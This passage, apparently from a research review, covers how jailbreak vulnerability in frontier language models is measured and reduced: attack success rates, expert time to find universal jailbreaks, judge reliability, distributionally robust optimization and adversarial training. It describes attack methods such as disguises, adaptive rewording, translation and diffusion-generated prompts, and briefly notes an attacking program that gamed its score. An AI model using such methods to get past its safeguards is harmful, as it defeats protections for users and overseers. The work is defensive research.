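*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, provides a cleaner comparison on more recent models. The first version, from June 2026, covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later version adds Fable 5.1. Every attack started from the same list of 7,826 harmful requests. An open model without safety training served as the attacker, so no human expert was involved.

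| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Adaptive search looks about 50 times as effective as fixed disguises against Opus 4.8, and about 140 times as effective against Fable 5. Part of this gap comes from how the study counts attempts. It tried six disguises on each request and counted each as a separate attempt, but counted a whole adaptive search as one. The 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 covered at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the list, and the 17 against Fable 5 covered at most 0.2%. Per request, adaptive search was still at least 8 times as effective against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as effective against Fable 5. When it succeeded, it usually did so within one or two rounds of revision.

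Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on both attacks that were tried on the two models. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. The change also varied by subject, and for an attacker who cares about only one subject, the rate for that subject is the one that matters. Under adaptive search, the attack success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. On requests about psychological manipulation, the combined rate for rewording and adaptive search was 45.6%, far above Fable 5.1's overall 8.2%.

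Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the prompts in these two attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered prompts, adaptive search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage under this attack comes mostly from refusing to engage more often. Those refusals still hinder attackers, for whom the lower overall success rate is what matters. The distinction matters more to ordinary users, who may also get no answer when they ask something harmless.

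All of these percentages depend on the judges. A scoring model flagged possible successes, and five models from different companies reviewed them. An answer counted as a success if at least four of the five voted for it. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. For Opus 4.8, the combined success rate for rewording and adaptive search was 5.8% under the four-vote rule. It would have been 10.4% if one vote had been enough and 1.4% if the vote had to be unanimous. Fable 5 was the safest of the three models under every rule, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. The panel never saw answers that the scoring model missed, so all of these rates may leave out some successes.

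Automated judges can also fail in less obvious ways. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacking program sometimes learned to raise its score without succeeding, so they checked their successes by hand. Franco describes answers that begin with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. A judge that looks only at the opening could easily misread these as refusals.

Even a perfect judge of the text would not measure harm. An insulting message is harmful in itself, but the harm from instructions depends on whether they are correct, whether the user could have found them elsewhere, and whether the user has the skill and intention to follow them. An 8% success rate on a list of harmful requests doesn't mean that 8% of would-be criminals get useful help. The success rate also gives mild and catastrophic violations equal weight.

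### How long experts need

For the most dangerous requests, the amount of work a skilled attacker has to do may be a more informative measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak on certain kinds of malicious request as another released six months earlier. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, had found weaknesses in every system it examined.

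The institute's researcher Xander Davies gave the underlying times in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, about 42-fold. The UK government describes the same improvement as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one general method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

The improvement is limited to areas where developers have invested. For one model, Davies said, experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate work on safeguards. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

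In spring 2026, the institute's experts took a similar time, six hours, to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version had fixed the weakness.

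Hours of expert time can't be converted into a failure rate over P, or into the chance that a particular user succeeds. Most people couldn't do in seven hours what these specialists did, and some would give up after the first refusal. But a universal jailbreak has to be found only once. If the finder shares it with a thousand others, seven hours of work comes to about 25 seconds each, and the recipients need no skill. Shen and colleagues found that one highly effective jailbreak had stayed online for more than 240 days. The protection from a seven-hour search therefore depends a great deal on how quickly the developer notices and blocks new prompts.

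## What does distributionally robust optimization offer instead of an average?

A developer can expect attackers to send unusual prompts without knowing which ones. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) deals with this uncertainty by picking the safeguards that do best under the worst prompt distribution in an ambiguity set.

### The problem and its history

Let θ (theta) stand for the developer's choices, such as how to train the model and how readily a filter triggers, and let f_θ(x) be the resulting prompt failure rate. The DRO problem is

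min over θ of max over Q in the ambiguity set of Σ Q(x) f_θ(x)

The worst distribution Q can depend on θ. This suits a released model, because attackers can try it out before deciding which prompts to send.

Suppose the developer in the invented example could replace the model with one that fails on 0.03% of everyday prompts, 0.3% of sensitive ones, 3% of borderline ones and 5% of disguised ones.

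| Version | Mean failure rate under P | Mean if disguised prompts grow to 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.076% | 0.44% |
| Replacement | 0.086% | 0.13% |

The original is slightly better on average. If the ambiguity set contains both distributions, DRO picks the replacement, because its worst mean is 0.13%, compared with 0.44% for the original.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also describe a form of DRO that puts the worst case into a constraint. A language model developer would then maximize helpfulness while keeping the worst-case mean failure rate at or below ε, so refusing everything would no longer be the best solution.

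Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lies between stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, assumes one known distribution, P, and minimizes the average loss under it. DRO gives the same answer if its ambiguity set contains only P. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and minimizes the loss in the worst case from a given collection. DRO gives that answer if its ambiguity set contains every distribution over those cases, including the one that puts all its probability on the worst prompt.

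Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing demand. Scarf assumed that the vendor knew only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. More recent work often starts from a distribution estimated from data and considers the worst case among all distributions within some distance of it.

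One motivation for DRO is the "optimizer's curse". A developer who tests many versions of a model on the same prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures will tend to pick a version that did well partly by luck. That version will probably do worse on new prompts, even if they come from the same distribution.

Most of this literature uses the worst case to guard against not knowing the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximization "nature's subproblem", but in the example of a vendor deciding how many newspapers to stock, the buyers aren't trying to cause losses. Attackers do look for prompts that make a language model fail, so the maximization is closer to a description of what they do.

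### Which attackers does the set contain?

A moment set contains every distribution that matches certain averages. Suppose a developer knows only that prompts average 300 tokens. At most 10% of them can be 3,000 tokens or longer, because a larger share would push the average above 300. If only such long prompts could cause failures, the failure rate could not exceed 10%. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, which Kuhn and colleagues interpret as the solution to a DRO problem.

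Moment sets can include prompts that nobody has sent before, but whether a set includes an attacker may have little to do with how dangerous that attacker is. The set in this example includes an attacker who always sends the same 300-token jailbreak but excludes one whose jailbreaks are all 555 tokens long, the average length in the collection by Shen and colleagues.

A φ-divergence ball contains every distribution Q for which

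Σ P(x) φ(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ ρ

Here φ (phi) is a convex function that equals 0 when the ratio is 1, so prompts that stay equally common add nothing to the divergence. For a ratio s, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses s ln s − s + 1, chi-squared uses (s − 1)², and total variation uses |s − 1|/2. These balls can include distributions in which attackers have made existing prompts more common, for instance by copying a jailbreak that already appears in the traffic. Whether they also include distributions with new prompts depends on φ.

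A Wasserstein ball can include attackers whose prompts are close to ordinary ones, even if nobody has sent those exact prompts before.

With a mixture set, the developer chooses several known distributions of prompts, such as ordinary chat, coding questions and attacks written by testers, and includes every weighted combination of them. A mixture's failure rate is the weighted average of the rates for its distributions, so no mixture is worse than the worst single distribution. This covers an attacker who draws prompts at random from a known distribution, however rare such prompts are in ordinary traffic, but not one who selects particular prompts from it. If disguised prompts were the worst distribution, and the model always failed on 40% of them and never on the rest, the worst mixture would have a failure rate of 40%, but an attacker who found the failing prompts would succeed every time.

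### Giving the worst prompts more weight

A KL ball contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one requires a search over only a single number, λ:

worst-case mean = inf over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ log E[exp(f(x)/λ)] ]

The average E is over prompts from P, log is the natural logarithm, and "inf" means the lowest value the expression can reach or approach. Other measures of loss can replace f(x). The formula follows from a general duality theorem in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, and the reasoning behind it can be put in four steps:

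1. Imagine an opponent who chooses Q but pays λ for each nat of KL divergence from P. The opponent wants the highest mean failure rate after subtracting this charge.
2. The best choice is to multiply the probability of each prompt by exp(f(x)/λ) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The opponent's score is then λ log E[exp(f(x)/λ)].
3. An opponent who stays within the radius ρ pays at most λρ. The mean failure rate therefore can't exceed that score plus λρ.
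4. This limit holds for every λ, and the lowest of the limits equals the worst-case mean.

The exponential gives much more weight to prompts with high failure rates. With a radius of 0.1 nats in the invented example, the best λ is about 0.109. The multipliers are then about 1.001 for everyday prompts, 1.01 for sensitive ones, 1.2 for borderline ones and 39 for disguised ones. After rescaling, disguised prompts make up 3.7% of traffic instead of 0.1%, and the mean failure rate rises from 0.076% to 1.5%. A smaller radius leads to a larger λ, which brings the multipliers closer to 1 and the result closer to the ordinary average.

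Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018) mention a related result in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*. For decisions made in sequence, penalizing KL divergence instead of setting a fixed radius is equivalent to using an exponential utility function, a standard way to represent risk aversion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives more weight to bad prompts in a simpler way. The worst 1% of traffic in the example consists of all the disguised prompts, which are 0.1% of traffic, and all the borderline ones, which are 0.9%. The mean failure rate over this 1% is

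0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

CVaR is also a worst-case average over a set of distributions. If an opponent can make any prompt up to 100 times as common, the most damaging choice is to raise disguised prompts to 10% of traffic and borderline prompts to 90%, which again gives 5.8%. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues explain that every risk measure satisfying certain consistency conditions equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions.

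A developer who uses CVaR should specify whether the worst 1% refers to prompts or answers. If each harmful answer scores 1 and each harmless answer scores 0, the CVaR of the answers is 7.6%, because all 760 harmful answers per million fall within the worst 10,000. This figure is higher because the opponent can select among the model's random answers as well as among prompts.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case mean failure rate |
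|---|---|
| P alone | 0.076% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats | 1.5% |
| Any prompt up to 100 times as common (CVaR over the worst 1%) | 5.8% |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | 8.9% |
| Any mixture of the four observed groups | 40% |
| Any mixture of all five groups | 100% |

The unseen prompts affect only the last row, however large the KL radius is. A ball of 6.9 nats already includes a distribution made up entirely of disguised prompts, so the worst case stays at 40% for any larger radius.

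Developers also have to estimate these figures from a sample. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no disguised ones. The highest observed failure rate would then be 2%, so the estimated worst case couldn't exceed 2% at any KL radius.

### Prompts outside the support

KL and chi-squared balls exclude unseen prompts because φ(s)/s grows without limit as s increases. Total variation balls can include them because φ(s)/s approaches 1/2 instead.

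Even with total variation, the result depends on whether the set allows prompts outside the support of P. Kuhn and colleagues note that the DRO literature often adds a condition that excludes them. With a radius of 0.01, the worst distribution moves 1% of traffic from everyday prompts to the most dangerous prompt allowed. This raises the mean failure rate to 0.48% if the set allows only observed prompts, and to 1.08% if it also allows unseen ones. To calculate the second figure in practice, a developer would need to know the highest failure rate over all possible prompts, and the only safe assumption is 100%.

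Reversing the order of P and Q in the KL divergence also allows unseen prompts. If unseen prompts replace a random 1% of ordinary traffic, the reversed divergence is only about 0.01 nats, but it becomes infinite if Q omits any ordinary prompt. A ball defined by this divergence can therefore include the traffic of a service with a few attackers, but not the traffic of an attacker who sends only jailbreaks.

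A KL ball centered on a log of past prompts has a further problem, which is that it contains only distributions over prompts in the log. Many prompts in ordinary use are new, so even the next day's harmless traffic would fall outside the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that when data come from a continuous distribution, a KL ball around a sample cannot contain that distribution. Developers can avoid this problem by sorting prompts into groups and reweighting the groups, but this hides differences between prompts in the same group.

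### How far apart are two prompts?

Wasserstein balls can include new prompts, but the developer has to define a distance d(x, y) between any two prompts. The worst-case mean within a radius r is then

inf over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + E[ max over y of ( f(y) − λ d(x, y) ) ] ]

For each ordinary prompt x, the formula uses the replacement y that maximizes the failure rate minus λ times the distance between x and y. The result depends on which replacements count as close.

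One option is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Counting in words, "How do I pick a lock?" is six edits away from its French translation, "Comment crocheter une serrure ?", because four words need replacing and two need deleting. It is only one edit away from "How do I pick a color?" A ball that allowed six edits per prompt would include the translation, but also every other question of up to six words. Edit distance is therefore more useful for typing errors and small changes of wording than for translations.

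Another option is to measure the distance between embeddings, which are points that represent the meanings of texts. A good multilingual embedding should place the English and French questions near each other and the question about color farther away. A small ball could then include the translation, although this might not work with an embedding made only for English.

Prompts with similar meanings can have different failure rates. A model with weaker safety training in French might refuse the English question and answer the French one. The developer would have to test the French version too, since passing in English and being close in embedding distance wouldn't show that it was safe. A small ball may include disguised requests more easily, since most of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected were close to harmless prompts about games and stories.

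Suppose unseen prompts in the invented example are 0.5 units from every ordinary prompt, and the four ordinary groups are at least 0.5 units from one another. A Wasserstein radius of 0.005 allows 1% of traffic to move to unseen prompts, which raises the mean failure rate to about 1.08%. At a radius of 0.5, all the traffic can move there, and the rate reaches 100%.

At that radius, DRO is equivalent to ordinary robust optimization, because the worst-case mean equals the failure rate of the worst prompt. This happens whenever the radius is at least the average distance from ordinary prompts to the worst one. If embeddings place every text at distance 1 from a central point, no two texts are more than 2 units apart, so a radius of 2 is always enough. The probabilities in P then no longer affect the result, and a developer who relied on that result could block many harmless requests.

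Even a moderate radius can have unwanted effects, because the worst distribution may concentrate the entire allowed shift in one kind of data. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each region of the data its own limit. A developer could, for example, allow a larger shift in chemistry questions than in cooking questions. But someone would still have to draw the boundaries and choose the limits, and the method's statistical guarantees for finite samples have not yet been worked out.

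Calculating the worst case is also much harder for text than for many other kinds of data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to do it efficiently for numerical data and loss functions with a convenient mathematical shape, but there is no reason to expect f(x) to have such a shape. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst distribution around a sample exists, there is one that moves each data point to a single new place, except that it may split one point between two. For prompts, this means rewriting each logged prompt as a more dangerous one, within an overall limit on distance. The calculation is therefore a search for jailbreaks, and if it misses the most effective ones, the calculated worst case will be too low.

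### How large should the radius be?

Statistical theory can help if the only problem is that P comes from a limited sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use results that give the radius a Wasserstein ball around the sample needs to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. The worst-case loss within the ball is then an upper confidence limit on the expected loss for new data from the same source. The required radius shrinks as the sample grows.

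However, the radius can shrink very slowly. If the data spread out in m dimensions, the radius typically falls in proportion to N^(−1/m), where N is the sample size. Halving it then takes about 2^m times as much data, or about 10³⁰ times as much for an embedding that fully uses 100 dimensions.

Estimating the shares of a few groups is much easier. A random sample of 100,000 prompts from the invented example would usually contain between 80 and 120 disguised ones. A KL radius of about 0.00004 nats covers the sampling error in all four observed shares with roughly 95% confidence. The worst-case mean within that radius is about 0.088%, slightly above the true average of 0.076%.

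An attacker who sends only disguised prompts is 6.9 nats from P, more than 170,000 times as far. A larger sample would reduce the radius needed to cover sampling error, but the attacker would remain just as far from P. If a developer chose the radius this way, the ball would therefore cover less hostile behavior as the sample grew.

No comparable theory exists for an opponent's intentions. Past attacks provide some guidance, but covering even the jailbreaks copied into WildChat would require a KL radius too large for a useful guarantee. The next attack may also use prompts outside the distribution's support.

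Developers can instead set a limit on the mean failure rate and calculate the largest radius at which a model stays within it. With a limit of 1%, that radius is a KL divergence of about 0.05 nats for the original model in the example and about 0.68 nats for the replacement. Disguised prompts could become about 24 times as common before the original's mean failure rate reached 1%. Developers can use these radii to compare the two versions without predicting what attackers will do. Neither radius covers a person who sends only disguised prompts, for whom the failure rate is 40% with the original and 5% with the replacement.

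## Does training against the worst case protect a model from attackers?

Developers can use the worst case to train a model as well as to evaluate it. Robust fine-tuning gives more weight to the training examples on which the model does worst. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains the model on them. Both can improve a model's behavior on unfamiliar prompts, but published tests rarely include attackers who have adapted to the new training.

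### Reweighting the training data

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply DRO to both stages of RLHF, training the reward model and then training the language model to earn high rewards. They want the model to keep working well when users' prompts differ from the training prompts. Their ambiguity set is a total variation ball of radius ρ around the training data. Each update has four steps:

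1. Draw a minibatch, which is a small random group of training examples.
2. Calculate the model's loss on each example.
3. Find the weights that give the highest average loss while staying within a total variation of ρ from equal weights.
4. Change the model to reduce this weighted loss.

Suppose a minibatch has four examples, each weighted 25%, and ρ is 0.1. The worst-case weights move 10 percentage points from the example with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, leaving them with 15% and 35%. If ρ is 0.75 or more, the example with the highest loss gets all the weight.

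A total variation ball can include prompts that nobody has sent, but this procedure only reweights examples already in the minibatch. It can give more weight to a rare jailbreak in the training data, but a jailbreak that isn't in the data has zero weight whatever the value of ρ.

Mandal and colleagues prove that their procedures come close to the best robust solution given enough data. The proofs assume that the reward model is linear, meaning it scores an answer by adding up fixed features with adjustable weights, and that the language model is log-linear, which is a similar assumption. Real language models learn their own features, so the proofs don't cover the models in the experiments. The proof for the language model also assumes that every prompt has at least some minimum probability ν (nu) in the training data, and the minibatch size it requires grows in proportion to 1/ν². With a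 million possible prompts, ν can be at most one in a million, so 1/ν² is at least a trillion.

For the experiments, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons between answers. They tested the reward model on RewardBench, a separate collection of answer pairs, by checking how often it gave the better answer a higher score:

| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
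|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 45.6% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 71.8% |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 96.9% | 45.0% | 80.4% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| Robust, ρ = 0.8 | 97.5% | 44.7% | 76.6% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| Robust, ρ = 1 | 96.1% | 41.7% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 73.4% |

The average was highest at ρ = 0.4, but safety accuracy didn't improve. Almost all of the improvement came from reasoning, mostly from one of seven groups of reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 71.1%.

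Robust training produced no clear safety gain in the language model either. After standard reinforcement learning, the model gave a higher probability to the better answer in 40.0% of the safety pairs, which is worse than guessing. The robust versions scored between 38.5% and 41.2%.

The robust version of DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons, did better on unfamiliar data. At ρ = 0.8, its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.2% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and from 69.0% to 70.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. At ρ = 1, accuracy on the second test fell to 56.5%. A radius of 1 allows any reweighting of the minibatch, so training can depend entirely on one unusual or mislabeled example. None of the main experiments involved attackers.

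### What shifts in other robust methods

An attacker changes the prompts, but several robust training methods mainly address changes in users' preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stressed worker asking for advice. Some users would prefer sympathy and others practical suggestions, so a model trained on the first group's preferences may disappoint the second. A model that handles this difference well may still comply with a disguised request for weapon instructions, because the disguise changes the prompt rather than people's view of the answer.

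Xu and colleagues developed two robust versions of DPO. The KL version gives examples with high losses exponentially more weight. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty that is larger when small changes to a training example change the loss more. Both ambiguity sets contain distributions over whole examples (the prompt, the two answers and the preference between them), but the experiments change the preferences.

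In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while the robust versions stayed fairly stable. In a broader test of Llama-3.1-8B, one KL-based robust version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36.

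Their proofs also assume a log-linear model, and the robust estimates converge more slowly than those of ordinary DPO. Halving the error in the model's parameters takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, find a gap in this analysis because it applies a bound for fixed parameters to parameters chosen using the data. They close the gap and, under further assumptions, prove that the robust methods can converge as fast as ordinary ones.

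Sahu and Wells's own method, DRO-REBEL, builds on the REBEL algorithm. In REBEL, the language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training adjusts the language model so that the change in the answers' relative probabilities matches the difference in their rewards. DRO-REBEL minimizes the error in this match under the worst distribution of prompts, answer pairs and reward differences. Sahu and Wells report that it gets better results than earlier methods when preferences or objectives change.

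In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) split the model's own answers into segments, mostly at tokens to which the model had given a probability below 5%, and give more weight to segments with high losses. This method, DRTO, lets training concentrate on the step where a solution went wrong. With the chi-squared version, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 18.0% to 22.4%. With the KL version, accuracy on Spanish translations of school mathematics problems rose from 66.0% to 67.6%. Each result comes from a single training run. Jin and colleagues call defenses against adversarial prompts "orthogonal" to their work and list the lack of guarantees against adversarial failures as a limitation.

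| Method | What can shift in the worst case | What the main tests changed | Attackers in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust RLHF and DPO with total variation | Weights on prompts and answer comparisons | Test datasets | None |
| Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO | Prompts, answers and preferences | Preferences | None |
| DRO-REBEL | Prompts, answer pairs and reward differences | Preferences and objectives | None |
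| DRTO | Weights on segments of answers | Language, format, subject and difficulty | None |

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, argue that robustness to shifts in the data isn't enough, because small changes to a model's parameters can also make it unsafe. In one analysis, fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case increase in the safety training loss. Their method therefore trains the model against the most damaging small changes to the parameters most closely tied to safety. An attacker who can only send prompts can't change the parameters, so any protection against jailbreaks would be indirect.

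### The inner search and the outer update

Adversarial training can use inputs that aren't in the original data. It solves a problem with two parts:

min over θ of the mean over training pairs of [ max over u of loss(x + u, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a harmful request, y is the harmful answer the model should avoid, and u is a change to the request. The inner search looks for the u that increases the loss the most. The outer update then changes θ to reduce the loss on the altered request. Training repeats the two steps, so each search targets the current version of the model.

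Searching for damaging changes to a prompt's words is slow because words can't change gradually. Continuous adversarial training instead changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The search can adjust these numbers a little at a time in whatever direction increases the loss. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, but training on them can still make the model more resistant to text attacks.

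A typical loss is

log(probability of the harmful answer) − log(probability of a refusal)

If the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 1% and the refusal 50%, the loss is about −3.9. If the inner search then finds a change that shifts these probabilities to 40% and 5%, the loss rises to about 2.1, and the outer update pushes it back down. To keep the model useful, training also includes harmless prompts and penalizes any change in how the model answers them.

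The inner search resembles finding the worst case in a Wasserstein ball, which replaces each ordinary prompt with a more dangerous one nearby. Both methods start from the prompts in a dataset, so both may miss a kind of request that is far from all of those prompts.

### Why ordinary rewordings get through

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* argues that earlier methods cover small changes to a fixed dataset but miss ordinary ways of rewording a request. A model might refuse a string optimized by a program, then answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. The paper attributes this to the dataset, which contains too few of the ways people can ask for the same thing. A better inner search for attacks can't fully make up for that if it stays close to the original prompts.

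The paper calls a prompt data-specific if a harmful answer is likely to follow it in language generally. Since models learn from much of the same text, such prompts tend to work on many of them. A model-specific prompt exploits a weakness in one model and usually fails on others. The optimized strings in earlier adversarial training are mostly model-specific.

The researchers used a diffusion language model to find data-specific prompts. Unlike an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, it can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can take a harmful answer and produce prompts that might have led to it. In a test with attacks on Llama3-8B, these prompts were more varied than optimized strings or random alterations and transferred to five other models much more often.

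The researchers call their method Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT):

1. Take the beginning of a harmful answer for each of 100 harmful behaviors.
2. Have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that fit each one.
3. Try these prompts on the target model, have a judge score the answers for harm, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behavior. This gives 1,600 training prompts.
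4. Apply continuous adversarial training to the 1,600 prompts, alongside harmless conversations.

### What the fidelity theorem covers

A theorem in the paper connects the diffusion model's prompts to real ones. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. For each harmful answer, compare the distribution of real prompts that lead to it with the diffusion model's distribution. If the total variation between them averages at most κ (kappa) over harmful answers, then

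| mean loss on real prompts − mean loss on diffusion prompts | ≤ 2Mκ

where both means use the worst change u to each prompt. The proof takes one harmful answer at a time. Moving probability from some prompts to others changes the mean loss by at most 2M times the amount moved, so the difference for that answer is at most 2M times the total variation. Averaging over the answers gives the bound.

For a failure rate, the same argument gives the earlier total variation bound, so the rate on real prompts can exceed the rate on diffusion prompts by at most κ. But κ is unknown because calculating it would require the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers. If the two distributions had no prompts in common, κ would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

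The theorem also covers the diffusion model's whole distribution, while the training set contains only 16 prompts per behavior, chosen because they were unusually effective. This choice probably makes the training more useful, but it takes the method further from the theorem's conditions. The theorem allows for the worst change to each prompt but averages over the prompts themselves. The researchers concentrate on likely prompts because they can train on only a limited number, but an attacker may choose a rare prompt that works.

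### How well the method worked

The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on 100 harmful behaviors from a different collection. They used five kinds of attack: optimized strings, rewordings by another model, random alterations of the text, sampling 1,000 answers to the unaltered request, and 1,024 prompts from the diffusion technique. An attack succeeded on a behavior if the judge scored any of the resulting answers as harmful. The last column of the table shows how often the models complied on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution.

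| Model and training | Diffusion prompts | Most successful other attack | Any of the five attacks | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama3-8B, continuous adversarial training | 88% | 13% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama3-8B, mixed adversarial training (MixAT) | 77% | 4% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 32% | 8% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 98% | 100% | 74.8% |
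| Qwen2.5-14B, continuous adversarial training | 92% | 14% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mixed adversarial training (MixAT) | 75% | 5% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 14% | 5% | 18% | 46.4% |

Compared with the best earlier method, DAT more than halved the attacks' combined success rate on Llama and cut it by about three-quarters on Qwen. The test used only 100 behaviors, so the 36% rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, much smaller than the improvement.

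Nearly all of the improvement over earlier methods came from resistance to the diffusion prompts. DAT trains on prompts from the same technique, which gives it an advantage over the other methods on this attack. Without the diffusion prompts, the combined success rate on Llama would be at most 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT, so DAT might not beat MixAT. The tests also leave out the changes of tense and language that the paper uses to explain why earlier methods fail. The results show that DAT protects well against new prompts of a kind it has trained on, but they are weaker evidence about other ordinary rewordings.

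Further experiments support combining varied prompts with an inner search. When the researchers trained Llama on the diffusion prompts without changing their embeddings, the diffusion attack succeeded on 23% of behaviors, but random alterations succeeded on 88%. When training used both the varied prompts and the inner search, random alterations never succeeded. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of diffusion prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

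The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. At the same level of compliance on XSTest, Llama resisted 78% of diffusion attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behavior, and 39% after training on the 16 least effective. After training on a single effective prompt per behavior, it resisted 46%.

Scores on a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge changed by less than two percentage points. But the models became less willing to answer. Compliance on XSTest fell by about 20 percentage points on Llama and 28 on Qwen, although other forms of adversarial training had similar effects. Adjusting the training could keep compliance closer to the original, but the model then resisted fewer attacks.

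### Asking for the same behavior in every context

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the observation that models refuse a plain request but then answer a disguised version of it. Its training method groups prompts with the same intent and penalizes differences in how well the model handles them.

A simple penalty on differences in loss has a serious flaw, because the model can reduce it by getting worse at the easier prompts. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on a multiple-choice version of a request and 0.5 on a disguised version. Raising the multiple-choice loss to 0.5 removes the difference just as well as lowering the disguised loss to 0.1. Wang and colleagues prove that when the penalty's weight exceeds one divided by the difference (1/0.4 = 2.5 here), training can lower its total objective by raising the loss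 on the easier version.

Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), prevents the penalty from doing this. It treats prompts with answers that a simple rule can check, such as multiple-choice questions, as anchors. The other prompts, which include common jailbreak templates, need a less reliable model as judge. The penalty is

Σ (loss on an open-ended prompt − loss on the anchor)²

and training treats the anchor's loss as a fixed number when calculating how to reduce this sum. The penalty can therefore change the model's behavior on open-ended prompts but doesn't directly push it to do worse on the anchor. If the loss on an open-ended prompt is lower than the anchor's, the penalty pushes it up. Wang and colleagues want this because an unusually good score may mean that the model has learned to fool the judge, but the same pressure could also hold back a real improvement.

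They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, and measured how often it handled every prompt in a group correctly. The prompts behind the safety results below were made with different models and procedures than the training prompts. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement learning methods.

| Model | Individual prompts correct | Whole groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 13.7% |
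| GRPO with the simple penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.2% | 60.8% |
| GSPO | 70.6% | 16.7% |
| GSPO with AIR | 93.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.1% | 26.5% |

AIR raised the share of safety groups with no mistakes from 13.7% to 60.8% under GRPO. The average increase across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics was 33.5 percentage points. These gains are large, but about four in ten safety groups still contained at least one mistake. That figure isn't an attack success rate, because the groups also include the multiple-choice anchors, so a mistake isn't necessarily a harmful answer.

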